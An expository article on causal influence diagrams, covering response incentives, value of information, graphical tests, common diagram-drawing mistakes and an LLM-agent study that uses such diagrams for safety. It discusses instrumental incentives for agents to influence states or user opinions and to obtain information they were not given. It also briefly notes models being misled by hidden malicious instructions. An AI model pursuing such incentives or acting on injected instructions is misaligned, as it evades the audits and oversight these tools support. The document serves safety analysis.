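# Response incentives and value of information in causal influence diagrams

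## The two questions and the models in which they are asked

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem in which each node is a variable. The arrows show which variables influence which others, what the decision-maker knows when it chooses, and which outcomes count towards its goal. The decision-maker, or agent, may be a person or a program. Researchers in AI safety and fairness use these diagrams to work out from a system's design which kinds of behaviour its objective would favour, often before the system is trained.

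People who must approve or audit a system usually have a narrower question. A university that wants software to predict applicants' grades may ask whether the predictions will depend on race. The operator of an autonomous machine may ask whether it will obey an instruction to stop. In general terms, they want to know whether the system's best policy (the best available rule for turning observations into decisions) must depend on some variable X, given what the system observes and what earns it reward.

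A decision can "depend on" a variable X in two senses. If the agent would gain by seeing X before it decides, X has positive value of information. If changing X would change the agent's decision under every optimal policy, X has a response incentive. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) separates the two with the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. The pilot would gain by knowing the altitude, but the pilot's decisions cannot respond to a change in altitude because no information about it reaches the cockpit. The paper's other example is a lecturer who must choose whether to put a lecture online. Illness among the students affects attendance, and the lecturer would like to know about it but cannot know it in advance. The reviews of the lecturer's latest paper have arrived but are irrelevant to the choice. Only the number of graduate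 students in the class is both known and relevant, so it is the only one of the three that can have a response incentive.

The two answers can also differ the other way round, and an auditor is more likely to miss this case. A grade predictor that is already given an applicant's high school may become no more accurate if it is also given the applicant's race. But if race influences which school people attend, a different race could have led to a different school and therefore a different prediction. An auditor who asked only whether race was worth observing would find no problem with this system.

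Both questions are about the best policies for a given set-up, not the inner workings of a particular program. They apply to a real system only to the extent that it is, in the phrase of Carey and colleagues, "smart enough" to do what serves its goals.

### Structural causal models

Asking what would happen "if something changed X" requires a model that contains more than correlations. The usual choice is the structural causal model of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has four parts: a set of variables of interest; a noise term for each variable, representing whatever the model leaves out; a function for each variable, which computes its value from its noise term and its parents (the variables with an arrow into it); and a probability distribution under which the noise terms are independent of one another. No variable may depend on itself through a chain of functions. The noise terms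 are the only source of randomness, so once they have a definite setting ε, evaluating the functions in order gives the value W(ε) of every variable W. The probability of an event is the total probability of the noise settings that produce it.

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) illustrates this with a garden sprinkler and a lawn. The sprinkler is on or off with equal probability. Nine lawns in ten are healthy only if the sprinkler is on, and one in ten is healthy only if it is off. A healthy lawn is therefore good evidence that the sprinkler is on, raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.9.

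An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. Its effects therefore spread only in the direction of the arrows. If a gardener lays healthy turf, which is do(lawn = healthy), the probability that the sprinkler is on stays at 0.5, because the lawn's condition does not affect the sprinkler. If the gardener instead switches the sprinkler on, the lawn is healthy with probability 0.9.

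The potential response Wₓ is the value that a variable W would take under the intervention do(X = x). The intervention leaves the noise setting ε unchanged, so one can compare W(ε) with Wₓ(ε) to see whether the same lawn, in the same circumstances, would have fared differently. Suppose that the lawn is healthy and we want the probability that it would have been healthy with the sprinkler off. Given that it is healthy, there is a probability of 0.9 that it needs water and the sprinkler is on, and 0.1 that it thrives when dry and the sprinkler is off. Only the second kind of lawn would be healthy with the sprinkler off, so the probability is 0.1.

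That last number depends on the functions, and no experiment could determine it. Take a second model, in which one lawn in ten is always healthy, eight follow the sprinkler, and one is never healthy. Switching the sprinkler on still gives a healthy lawn with probability 0.9, and switching it off still gives one with probability 0.1. But the probability that a healthy lawn would have been healthy without water is now 0.2. (Carey prints proportions of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 for the second model, which would give 0.95 with the sprinkler on; with 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the two models agree under every intervention.) Questions of this third kind, called counterfactual, need the full structural model. One such question is whether a decision would have been different had X been different.

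### Causal influence diagrams

A structural causal model has no way to represent choice. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021), whose definitions are now the common starting point, adds choice in two steps, first in the graph and then in the functions.

The graph is a causal influence diagram (CID), a directed acyclic graph, which means that following the arrows never leads back to the same node. It has three kinds of node. The agent sets the decision nodes. Utility nodes hold the quantities whose sum the agent tries to maximise, and they have no outgoing arrows. All other nodes are structure nodes, also called chance nodes. An arrow into a structure or utility node represents causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the agent can observe the variable at the arrow's tail when it decides, though it may not use it.

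Their main example is a hypothetical university that uses a model to predict the grades of new students. An applicant's race influences which high school they attend, the school influences the quality of their education, and education influences the grade they will get at university. The predictor receives two observations, high school and gender. Its decision is the predicted grade, and its utility is accuracy, which depends on the predicted grade and the true one. The diagram therefore has seven arrows:

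- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade and gender → predicted grade
- predicted grade → accuracy

Race has no arrow into the decision, so it is not an input to the predictor. The only arrow from gender goes into the decision, because gender has no effect on performance in this imagined cohort.

### Adding numbers, and choosing a policy

The diagram shows which variables influence which others, but not how strongly. A structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"), adds a function for every variable except the decision, and probabilities for the noise. All variables have finitely many possible values. Many SCIMs share any given diagram, and graphical tests aim to establish what holds for all of them.

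Everitt and colleagues give only arrows for the university, without numbers. The functions in the following table are invented rather than estimated, and every variable is limited to the values 0 and 1 to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Variable | Kind of node | Parents | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | structure | none | a fair coin |
| High school | structure, observation | race | equals race, flipped with probability 0.2 |
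| Education | structure | high school | copies high school |
| Grade | structure | education | equals education, flipped with probability 0.1 |
| Gender | structure, observation | none | an independent fair coin |
| Predicted grade | decision | high school, gender | none, until the agent adopts a policy |
| Accuracy | utility | grade, predicted grade | 1 if the two match, otherwise 0 |

A policy supplies the function missing from the sixth row. It maps the observations, and possibly a random draw, to a decision. With a policy, the SCIM has a function for every variable and is therefore an ordinary structural causal model, in which expected utilities, interventions and potential responses all have definite values. A policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility.

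In the university model, a deterministic policy assigns a prediction to each of the four combinations of high school and gender, so there are sixteen such policies. The four combinations are equally likely. In each, predicting the high school value is right with probability 0.9, and predicting the opposite is right with probability 0.1. A policy that predicts the high school value in k of the four cases therefore has expected utility 0.1 + 0.2k. Always predicting 1 matches the high school value in two cases and scores 0.5, as does predicting by gender. Predicting the high school value every time scores 0.9, and this is the only optimal policy, because randomising would mix in worse predictions.

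The same model gives an example of a potential response. For an applicant with race 0 and no flip in the school variable, the high school and the prediction are both 0. Under do(race = 1), with the noise unchanged, both become 1. If the noise does flip the school variable, the prediction goes from 1 to 0 instead, so the intervention changes the prediction in both cases, even though the predictor has no access to race.

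Value of information needs less of this framework than response incentives do. Finding it means comparing two expected utilities, which takes only ordinary conditional probabilities, and Everitt and colleagues note that their results on it do not even require the arrows to be causal. Response incentives are defined by comparing a decision with its own potential response under the same noise, which requires the arrows to be causal throughout the diagram, including upstream of the decision.

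### Reading independence from the arrows

Both graphical tests rely on d-separation, which shows when one variable can carry no information about another, given a set Z of variables whose values are already known. To apply it, one checks every path between the two variables, where a path may run along arrows or against them. Each run of three consecutive nodes on a path has one of three patterns.

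In a chain A → B → C, information passes between A and C unless B is in Z. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a burglar who sets off an alarm, which prompts a call from the security company. The call is evidence of a burglary, but it adds nothing for somebody who already knows that the alarm went off.

The same rule applies to a fork, A ← B → C. The same paper describes a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The system cannot measure physical activity, so it must rely on a step counter. The relevant path is step count ← physical activity → fitness, and the step count is informative about fitness because both reflect activity. If the system could measure activity, the path would be closed and the step count would give it no further information about fitness.

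Colliders, A → B ← C, behave the opposite way. They block information by default and let it through if B, or any descendant of B, is in Z. For example, a burglary and a small earthquake can both set off an alarm (burglary → alarm ← earthquake). If we know nothing about the alarm, an earthquake doesn't change the probability of a burglary. But once we know the alarm has sounded, learning of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. A call from the security company also opens the path, because the call is a descendant of the alarm.

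A path is active if every triple of consecutive nodes on it lets information through, and blocked otherwise. The set Z d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them; otherwise they are d-connected. Everitt and colleagues' 2021 definition also counts a path as blocked if either endpoint is in Z.

A longer path in the university diagram combines these patterns. Suppose we know the predicted grade and the high school, and want to check whether gender gives any further information about accuracy. The direct route, gender → predicted grade → accuracy, is a chain whose middle node is known, so it is closed. The other route is gender → predicted grade ← high school → education → grade → accuracy. Its first collider, the predicted grade, is open because the prediction is known. The route then passes through the fork predicted grade ← high school → education, whose middle node is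 also known, so the path is closed there. There are no other routes, so the two known variables d-separate gender from accuracy.

If Z d-separates two variables, they are independent given Z in every model with that graph, whatever the functions. If they are d-connected given Z, they are dependent in at least one such model, and Carey, citing a result from 1995, adds that they are dependent in almost all. The graph alone therefore doesn't settle whether d-connected variables are dependent in a particular model. In the university diagram, race and high school are adjacent, so they are d-connected even when education is known. With the functions in the table, however, education is an exact copy of high school, so knowing education reveals high school, and race adds no further information about it.

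### Where the framework comes from

The older of the two questions concerns the value of information, which Ronald Howard defined in 1966 within decision analysis, the discipline of helping people choose well under uncertainty. Influence diagrams followed in the mid-1970s and, as Matheson (2005) recalls, replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees with a single picture. They were intended partly to be understood by clients, and *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005, reprinted from a 1984 paper) opens with the complaint that mathematical formalism communicates poorly with most people.

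These diagrams were not officially causal. Heckerman and Shachter (1994), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, report that decision analysts had avoided the notion of causality, largely because nobody had defined it precisely. They proposed a definition and introduced their own "causal influence diagram", an influence diagram in which the decisions make no further difference to a variable once its parents have fixed values. Their condition is weaker than today's because it constrains what lies downstream of a decision but leaves the direction of the arrows upstream partly open. It is therefore too weak for response incentives, which concern what reaches the decision from upstream.

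Pearl's structural models supplied the missing part, and in 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid combined them with influence diagrams under the name "functional influence diagram". Everitt and colleagues renamed it SCIM and formalized the definition. However, Dawid (2014) prefers a decision-theoretic treatment of causality without potential responses or deterministic functions, which he considers more straightforward both philosophically and mathematically. The two sprinkler models show why one might object to the functional approach, since they differ only in a quantity that no experiment on the sprinkler and the lawn can measure.

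Analysts traditionally drew influence diagrams to advise the person making the decision. Everitt and colleagues instead draw them as outside designers or overseers, to predict what a machine learning system will do if training succeeds in optimising its objective. Cognitive scientists had made a similar move in the decade before, using influence diagrams with causal arrows to model how people make decisions. The 2021 definitions and tests cover diagrams with a single decision. That is enough for supervised learning, where the decision is a prediction, and for bandit problems, where each choice brings its own reward. It is also enough for Markov decision processes, the standard kind of sequential task, if one treats the choice of the whole policy as the decision.

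## Drawing the diagram, and the mistakes that change the answer

The graphical tests assume the diagram is correct. If an arrow is missing or points the wrong way, they still return an answer, with no sign of the mistake. It helps to draw the diagram in a fixed order, from the decision outwards.

1. Name the decision and the process that optimises it. In the university example, the training procedure chooses the rule that produces the predicted grade.
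2. Write down the utility that training actually optimises, which may differ from what the designers want. The university wants to find able students, but training rewards predictions that match recorded grades. If markers have favoured one gender, the diagram needs an arrow from gender to grade, and gender becomes worth observing.
3. List the inputs that the system has when it decides, and draw an information link from each. The list should come from the data that the program receives, not from a description of what it is supposed to use.
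4. Add the causes of the inputs and of the utility, and continue upstream at least as far as the variables in question. An auditor who asks about race must include race, although the predictor never receives it.
5. Add every common cause of two variables in the diagram, even if nobody can measure it.

The last step is necessary because the noise terms of a SCIM are independent. An influence on a single variable can stay in that variable's noise term, but an influence on two variables would make their noise terms dependent. In the earlier calorie example, physical activity influences both the step count and fitness. An analyst who left it out because the system cannot measure it would draw only step count → recommended calories → fitness. The only path from step count to fitness in that diagram goes through the recommendation, so the analyst would conclude from the test that the step count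 has no value of information, even though it is the system's only evidence about activity.

*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) proposes a matching requirement for effects, which is that a diagram should include every shared effect of two of its variables. Someone may think the value of drinking orange juice doesn't depend on their medication, until they learn that the two together cause a nasty side effect. If a program that recommends drinks has a diagram without the side effect, the user's medication has no path to the user's wellbeing and appears not worth observing. Vassend treats the requirement as a tentative assumption, to be revised when someone discovers an effect that the diagram lacks.

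### Which way the arrows point

For response incentives, it is not enough to know which variables are related. Everitt and colleagues show this with two variables, X and Y, that the decision D does not influence. The agent observes X, and both X and D affect the utility U. In the true diagram, Y causes X:

- Y → X → D
- X → U and D → U

Suppose Y is 0 or 1 at random and X copies it. Reversing the arrow makes X random and has Y copy it. X and Y are equal in both versions, with the same probabilities, and every policy produces the same joint distribution of all four variables, so no amount of passive observation could tell the versions apart.

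The two diagrams differ in which variables can have a response incentive. Y can influence the decision only along a directed path, and it has such a path in the true diagram but not in the reversed one. Carey gives functions for the example in which U = X + D. With those functions, D = 1 is always best, so the agent has no need to respond to anything, and this model has no response incentive on Y even though the true diagram admits one.

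The incentive appears under a different utility. Let U be 1 if D equals X and 0 otherwise, so that the only optimal policy is to copy X. Suppose X and Y both happen to be 0, so the agent chooses 0. Under do(Y = 1), X and the decision both become 1 in the true model but stay at 0 in the reversed model. The value of information is the same in both models, because an agent that already knows X learns nothing more from Y.

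Both diagrams satisfy Heckerman and Shachter's weaker causal condition, which restricts only what the decision influences. Everitt and colleagues note that such a diagram becomes fully causal if every node is given an extra decision node as a parent. In practice, the analyst imagines being able to set each variable by hand, and checks the arrow from Y to X by asking whether setting Y would change X. If nobody knows, the analyst can test both versions of the diagram and rule out an incentive only if it is ruled out in both.

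### Whose decision it is

Many learning systems have several parts, and an analyst may be able to draw more than one of them as the decision-maker. Carey's example, which he credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is a Q-learning system. It learns a function q(s, d) that estimates the expected reward from decision d in state s, then picks the decision with the highest estimate.

The natural diagram shows an agent that chooses D to obtain reward. D influences the next state, which influences the reward, so the agent may gain by influencing the next state. This is called an instrumental control incentive. One could instead draw only the component that maximises q(s, d). Its utility depends only on the current state and the decision, so its effect on the next state is a side effect and the incentive disappears. The physical system is the same in both cases, and Carey points out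 that any harmful influence on the next state may still be finely tuned to the system's objective.

The choice can also change the value of information. Both diagrams could include an unobserved variable, such as the weather, that affects only the reward. An agent seeking reward might gain by observing the weather, but the component that maximises q(s, d) could not, because the weather has no path to q(s, d).

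*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers an experimental way to identify decisions. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Their simplest example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse moves as intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse can learn about the change, it starts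 going left.

Further experiments sort the variables into types:

- If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, the mouse stops adapting to the location of the cheese. The choice was adapting for the sake of its effects, so it is a decision.
- If finding the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. Its position mattered only as a means.
- Finding the cheese has no further effects to cut off, and the mouse adapts to changes in how it comes about. It is the utility.

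Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. Among other things, agents must respond optimally to every change and break ties consistently, and the experimenter must be able to make any variable follow any deterministic function of its parents. Without such assumptions, the procedure may label something a decision when it is not one. Few real systems allow all these experiments, but an analyst can also run them as thought experiments.

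The result depends on whether the experiment includes training. A trained program with a frozen policy will generally not adapt when its actions begin to have different effects, so it is not an agent by this definition. The program and its training process together are an agent, because retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy. This is why the first step is to identify the process that optimises the decision.

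Kenton and colleagues apply the procedure to an actor-critic system, which is closely related to the Q-learner. Its critic estimates the reward of each action, and its actor uses those estimates to choose actions. A diagram with the critic as the only agent implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, and they consider this conclusion wrong. Their procedure finds two agents, so the single-agent tests do not apply. However, a coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one reward-seeking agent is also accurate, and it shows the incentive. The same reasoning favours the reward-seeking diagram of the Q-learner. Carey still sees a problem, because the procedure depends on which things the analyst treats as ordinary variables and which as the functions that govern them.

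Even a correctly labelled diagram can leave unclear how its utility function was obtained. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing them. Kenton and colleagues object that developers often train such a model on past clicks. The click model would then reflect how posts change people's opinions, and the recommender would adapt to that influence through a route the diagram does not show. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the predictions must exclude the effects of changed opinions, but the diagram is the same whether or not the model is trained to exclude them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only if the functions for all non-decision variables are independent of one another. An analyst should therefore ask how the developers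 obtained the reward function, as well as what it contains.

### Missing arrows

The most serious mistake is to leave out an arrow that exists in the real system. The tests are sound, which means that when they rule out an incentive, no model with that diagram has it. A system with an additional arrow is not a model with that diagram, so it may have an incentive that the tests ruled out.

Suppose the university's auditor believes that a lottery assigns pupils to high schools, and so omits the arrow from race to high school. The diagram then has no path from race to the predicted grade, so the test rules out a response incentive and the auditor would approve the system. But in the numerical model from the previous section, changing an applicant's race always changes the optimal prediction. High school is a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected attribute. Everitt and colleagues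 warn that systems can gain access to such attributes through "unanticipated correlations" with their inputs.

An unnecessary arrow into a structure or utility node does less harm. A function need not depend on all of its arguments, so the real system still fits the larger diagram, and anything the test rules out is still absent. The extra arrow can cause a false alarm, but drawing it is the safer choice when in doubt.

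Information links need more care, because an unnecessary one can also hide an incentive. If the analyst of the calorie system wrongly assumed that it observed physical activity, the step count would appear redundant. The test would then rule out a response to the step count, although the real system has no other information to use.

Data can reveal some missing arrows. The auditor's diagram implies that race and high school are independent. Each variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the two should agree for about half of the applicants. In the numerical model they agree for 80%. This check requires records of race, and it cannot detect a reversed arrow, which leaves every probability unchanged.

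Carey observes that in incentive design the causal relationships often follow from choices about the agent and its objective. This helps most with the arrows into the decision and the utility, which engineers can read from the system's specification. The specification doesn't cover causal relationships in society, such as any effect of race on schooling.

### Diagrams drawn by language models

Drawing diagrams by hand takes time, and researchers have begun to use language models to do it. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had models draw a CID of their task before acting. The model receives the user's instruction and a list of possible actions, and adds nodes and arrows with functions built on PyCID, an open-source Python library for these diagrams. A text version of the diagram then goes into the model's prompt, with an instruction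 to reason about the consequences of each action. The model can revise the diagram after every step.

The researchers tested four models from 2024 on three sets of tasks. One set, RedCode-Exec, contains 4,050 cases in which a coding agent receives harmful code or a request for it. The table gives the percentage of these cases that each model refused.

| Model | Basic prompt | Safety prompt | With a CID |
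|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8 | 30.8 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.9 | 26.0 | 48.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.1 | 42.3 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3 | 22.3 | 34.8 |

Revising the diagram mattered most when the danger appeared only during the task. GPT-4o refused 80.0% of risky smartphone tasks when it could revise and 37.1% when it could not. On RedCode-Exec, where the danger is usually visible from the start, the difference was only half a percentage point. The method roughly tripled the cost of each action.

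These results concern the agents' behaviour, not the accuracy of their diagrams. An automatic check tests for structural faults such as cycles and disconnected parts, but not for whether the arrows are correct. The comparisons are with other prompts and with unrevised diagrams, so they do not show whether accurate arrows caused the improvement or whether any structured list of possible harms would have worked as well. Hahm and colleagues also report that Gemini and Qwen added incorrect nodes when they encountered malicious instructions hidden in a message or post.

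The diagrams also serve a different purpose from an auditor's. Their utility nodes include items such as "Privacy Violation", which an agent should care about whether or not its training rewarded that. Such a diagram may guide an agent towards safer behaviour, but it cannot show what the agent's actual objective favours.

Work from 2026 leaves the causal judgements to people or to established methods. Vassend proposes an algorithm that constructs influence diagrams from causal assumptions, which somebody must still supply. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026), which covers causal graphs in general, argues that AI agents should help prepare data, choose algorithms and explain results, but should not provide the causal evidence themselves. It recommends that every graph be traceable to the data, settings, diagnostic checks and user decisions behind it. For a CID, the record should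 also explain why arrows were left out, since a missing arrow can make a system look safer or fairer than it is.

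## Testing whether a variable is worth observing

After drawing the diagram, an analyst can ask which variables the agent would benefit from observing. V*(M) is the highest expected utility that any policy can reach in a model M. Suppose the agent observes X before making a decision D. If removing the information link X → D lowers V*(M) while every function stays the same, X is a material observation. Everitt and colleagues take this definition from a 2016 paper by Ross Shachter.

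Materiality applies only to variables that the agent already observes. For any other variable, the analyst first adds the link X → D and then asks whether X is material in the enlarged model. The size of the difference is the value of information (VoI):

VoI(X) = V*(model with X → D) − V*(model without X → D)

The value of information is never negative, because an agent can always ignore an extra observation. Carey gives the example of a player who earns 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed and 0 for a wrong guess. The player's best expected utility is 0.5 without seeing the coin and 1 after seeing it, so the value of observing the coin is 0.5.

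Decision analysts often express the difference in money and call it the value of clairvoyance. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (posted online in 2013) adds that the difference only approximates what the information is worth. The most a buyer should pay can differ from it if an extra dollar matters more to a poor buyer than to a rich one. For the agents considered here, the quantity of interest is utility itself, so the difference defines the value of information.

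The question makes sense only for variables that are not downstream of the decision D. A link from a descendant of D back into D would create a cycle, and the agent would need to know a result of its choice before making it. For example, a calorie recommender cannot observe the fitness its recommendation will produce. It could observe last month's fitness, but that is a different variable and needs its own node. Adding a permitted link requires no other change to the model, since the decision has no function until the agent adopts a policy.

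### The test on the arrows

Computing VoI requires all the functions and probabilities. The graphical test requires only the diagram:

1. Check that X is not a descendant of the decision D. If it is, stop.
2. Add the link X → D, if it is not already there.
3. Mark D and all observations other than X as known.
4. List the utility nodes downstream of D.
5. Look for an open path from X to any of those utility nodes, using the rules of d-separation.

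If there is an open path, X is a requisite observation in the enlarged diagram; otherwise it is nonrequisite. In symbols, X is nonrequisite if

X ⊥ **U**ᴰ | (**Pa**ᴰ ∪ {D}) \ {X}

where ⊥ stands for d-separation, **U**ᴰ is the set of utility nodes downstream of D, and **Pa**ᴰ is the set of observations. Everitt and colleagues prove that this test is sound and complete for diagrams with one decision. If X is nonrequisite, it has no value of information in any model with that diagram. If X is requisite, it has positive value in at least one such model, so the diagram admits value of information for X.

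Marking the other observations as known ensures that X counts only if it adds information they don't provide. Marking the decision as known closes the path X → D → utility. Otherwise, every observation would pass the test merely because some policy might react to it.

The restriction to downstream utilities excludes information that the agent cannot act on. Suppose the university's predictor also received a bonus that depended only on the number of applicants. That number would be informative about the predictor's total reward, but knowing it would not help, because no prediction could change the bonus.

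A useful observation therefore needs two paths that end at the same utility node. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) calls them the info path, which connects the observation to the utility, and the control path, which leads from the decision to the utility. The control path must follow the arrows, but the info path can also run against them.

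Step 2 makes the question precise but never changes the answer. A path that starts along the new link reaches D, which is known. If the path continues forwards from D, it is closed at D. If it turns back into another observation, it is closed at that observation, which is also known. So an analyst with many variables to check can skip drawing the links.

The 2019 preprint by Everitt and colleagues describes a way to check all variables in one search. Mark the decision and the observations, start at each utility node downstream of the decision, and walk backwards against the arrows. At an unmarked node, the walk may continue backwards or turn and go forwards. A walk that is going forwards may continue through an unmarked node, and it may turn backwards at a marked one. Every non-descendant of the decision that some walk reaches, including a marked observation where a walk has to stop, passes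 the test. (A walk going forwards may also turn back at an unmarked node that has a marked descendant, but following the arrows down to that descendant and back has the same effect.)

### Results for the university

The following table gives the test result, and the value of information under the invented functions from the first section, for each variable in the university diagram that is not downstream of the prediction.

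| Variable | Best route to accuracy | Result of the test | Value in the invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | → education → grade → accuracy, open | may have value | 0.4 |
| Gender | only through the predicted grade, closed | no value | 0 |
| Race | → high school → education → grade → accuracy, closed at high school | no value | 0 |
| Education | → grade → accuracy, open | may have value | 0 |
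| Grade | → accuracy, open | may have value | 0.1 |

The best policy from the first section, which uses high school, scores 0.9. Without high school, the predictor can only use gender or ignore it, and it scores 0.5 either way. The difference is 0.4, so high school is a material observation.

Race is informative about grades in this cohort, but all of its influence runs through high school, which is already an input to the predictor. Among applicants from the same high school, the probability of a good grade doesn't depend on race, so adding race would leave the best accuracy at 0.9.

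The test can show only that a variable may be worth observing, as the example of education illustrates. The path from education to accuracy is open, but the table of functions makes education an exact copy of the high school variable, so observing it would add nothing in this model. Education could be worth observing if some pupils received a better or worse education than was typical of their school.

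In the diagram, the true grade is not a descendant of the decision, because predicting a grade does not change it. We can therefore ask whether the grade is worth observing, even though it might seem impossible for the predictor to observe. A predictor that observed it would score 1 instead of 0.9. Step 1 excludes accuracy because it depends on the prediction.

### Effects, copies and causes of error

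A variable can be worth observing even if it doesn't affect the utility. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with the calorie recommender, which relies on a step count. Suppose that exercise also leaves the user with dirty gym clothes. The condition of the clothes doesn't affect fitness, but it is evidence of activity that the step count may have missed, because the path gym clothes ← physical activity → fitness is open.

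By contrast, an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count gives the system no new information. It is also evidence of physical activity, but its path to fitness runs through the step count, which the system already observes, so the path is blocked.

The same example includes the tracker's firmware, which affects the step count but not the user. If the recommender observes the step count, the path firmware → step count ← physical activity → fitness is open, because the step count is a collider. Firmware can therefore be worth observing, since it can help the recommender correct for the tracker's miscounts. But once the recommender observes the firmware, information about the tracker's designer adds nothing, because the designer matters only through the firmware.

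If an observed variable passes the test, an optimal decision may depend on it. If an unobserved variable passes, the agent might do better with access to it. The agent may partly infer such a variable from its other inputs, as the recommender infers physical activity from steps. If the diagram only approximates reality, the agent may also find a way to observe the variable directly, which Everitt and colleagues compare to a poker player sneaking a glance at an opponent's cards. The test can help a designer decide which information to protect and which inputs to supply.

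### The value depends on what else the agent sees

Suppose the university stops giving the predictor the applicant's high school. The path from race to accuracy is then open, so race may have value. In the numerical model, race matches the grade if neither the school variable nor the grade variable flips, or if both do. This happens with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Race alone is therefore worth 0.74 − 0.5 = 0.24, but it adds nothing if the predictor also has the high school.

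Values of information are also not additive. Observing high school alone is worth 0.4 and observing race alone is worth 0.24, but observing both is worth 0.4.

The whole can also be worth more than its parts. Take two independent fair bits, B₁ and B₂, and let the right answer be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The agent earns 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. Its best expected utility depends on what it sees:

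| What the agent sees | Best expected utility |
|---|---|
| Neither bit | 0.5 |
| B₁ only | 0.5 |
| B₂ only | 0.5 |
| Both bits | 1 |

If the agent sees only that B₁ is 1, the answer is 1 if B₂ is 0 and 0 if B₂ is 1, which are equally likely. Each bit therefore has no value alone but is worth 0.5 once the agent knows the other. A designer who measured the value of each bit separately would wrongly conclude that neither was worth collecting. The graphical test avoids this error because each bit influences the utility directly, so its path is open whether or not the agent sees the other bit.

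A faulty measuring device can have the same structure. Suppose the step counter gives only a high or low reading, and a fault that is present half of the time reverses it. Knowing only the reading, or only whether the fault is present, gives no information about whether the user has been active, but knowing both reveals it exactly. In this case, the answer obtained from the diagram itself changes with the recommender's inputs, because the path fault → reading ← activity → fitness is closed if the recommender does not see the reading and open if it does.

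Observing another variable can close a path, as observing high school does for race, or open one, as observing the reading does for the fault. So the analyst has to rerun the test for every variable of interest after any change to a system's inputs.

The definitions assume that the agent knows the probabilities in the model, which seems unrealistic for a system that has to learn them. Everitt and colleagues handle this by adding an unobserved node, Θ, that determines the unknown relationship. For example, a university might consider it equally likely that grades follow the high school variable or run opposite to it. Observing the high school variable is then worth nothing until the predictor learns which is true, after which it is worth 0.4, as before. Θ and high school combine in the same way as the two bits.

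### Why the agent can ignore every nonrequisite observation

The test is sound because d-separated variables are independent in every model with the diagram. If an observation X is nonrequisite, then given the values of the decision D and the other observations, the expected utility downstream of D is the same for every value of X. A decision that is best for one value of X is therefore best for all of them. The agent can choose such a decision for each combination of values of the other observations, and the resulting policy is optimal without using X.

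An agent that can ignore any one of several observations may not be able to ignore them all at once. Suppose a recommender has two step counters that always agree. It can ignore either counter if it keeps the other, but it cannot ignore both, so each counter is immaterial even though the pair is material. Carey allows for such cases by defining materiality for sets of observations as well as single ones.

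The graphical test removes neither counter. Physical activity causes both readings, so each has its own open path to fitness, and both are requisite. In general, the intersection property of d-separation prevents this problem. Let A and B be two observations, and let Z be a set of other known variables. If the utilities are d-separated from A given B and Z, and from B given A and Z, then they are d-separated from A and B together given Z alone.

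The proof is by contradiction. If a path from a utility to A or B were open given Z, it would reach one of the two first, say A. The part of the path from the utility to A would not pass through B, so adding B to the known variables could not close it. A would then be d-connected to the utility given B and Z, which contradicts the assumption. Ordinary statistical independence lacks this property. In the example of the two step counters, fitness is independent of either reading given the other, but not of both together.

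Everitt and colleagues apply the property repeatedly until it covers all nonrequisite observations. They conclude in their Lemma 25 that every single-decision model has an optimal policy that depends only on requisite observations. The construction starts from any optimal policy:

1. For each combination of values of the requisite observations, choose one combination of nonrequisite values that can occur with it.
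2. Whatever the nonrequisite observations actually are, decide as the original policy would if they had the chosen values.

The original decision was the best one for the chosen values. Given the requisite observations and the decision, the nonrequisite values do not change the expected utility, so the same decision is best for all of them. Utilities that are not downstream of the decision are the same under every policy, so they cannot affect the comparison. The new policy is therefore also optimal.

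(The published proof uses the same nonrequisite values throughout, which leaves a small gap. A distance calculated from 1,000 steps never occurs with a count of 5,000, and an optimal policy may do anything in a situation that never occurs. Choosing the values separately for each case, as in step 1, closes the gap.)

The VoI test is sound because, if X is nonrequisite after the analyst adds a link from X to the decision, some optimal policy does not use that link. That policy was already available without the link, so adding it does not change the maximum expected utility.

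### The minimal reduction

Lemma 25 justifies removing the information links from all nonrequisite observations. The resulting diagram, called the minimal reduction, has the same best expected utility as the original. In the university example, only the link gender → predicted grade is removed, leaving the other six arrows.

An optimal policy is easier to find in the smaller diagram, which cuts the predictor's deterministic policies from sixteen to four. With a third binary input, the full diagram would have allowed 256. The reduced set of policies always contains an optimal one but may exclude others, because an optimal policy can use a nonrequisite observation to break a tie between two equally good decisions.

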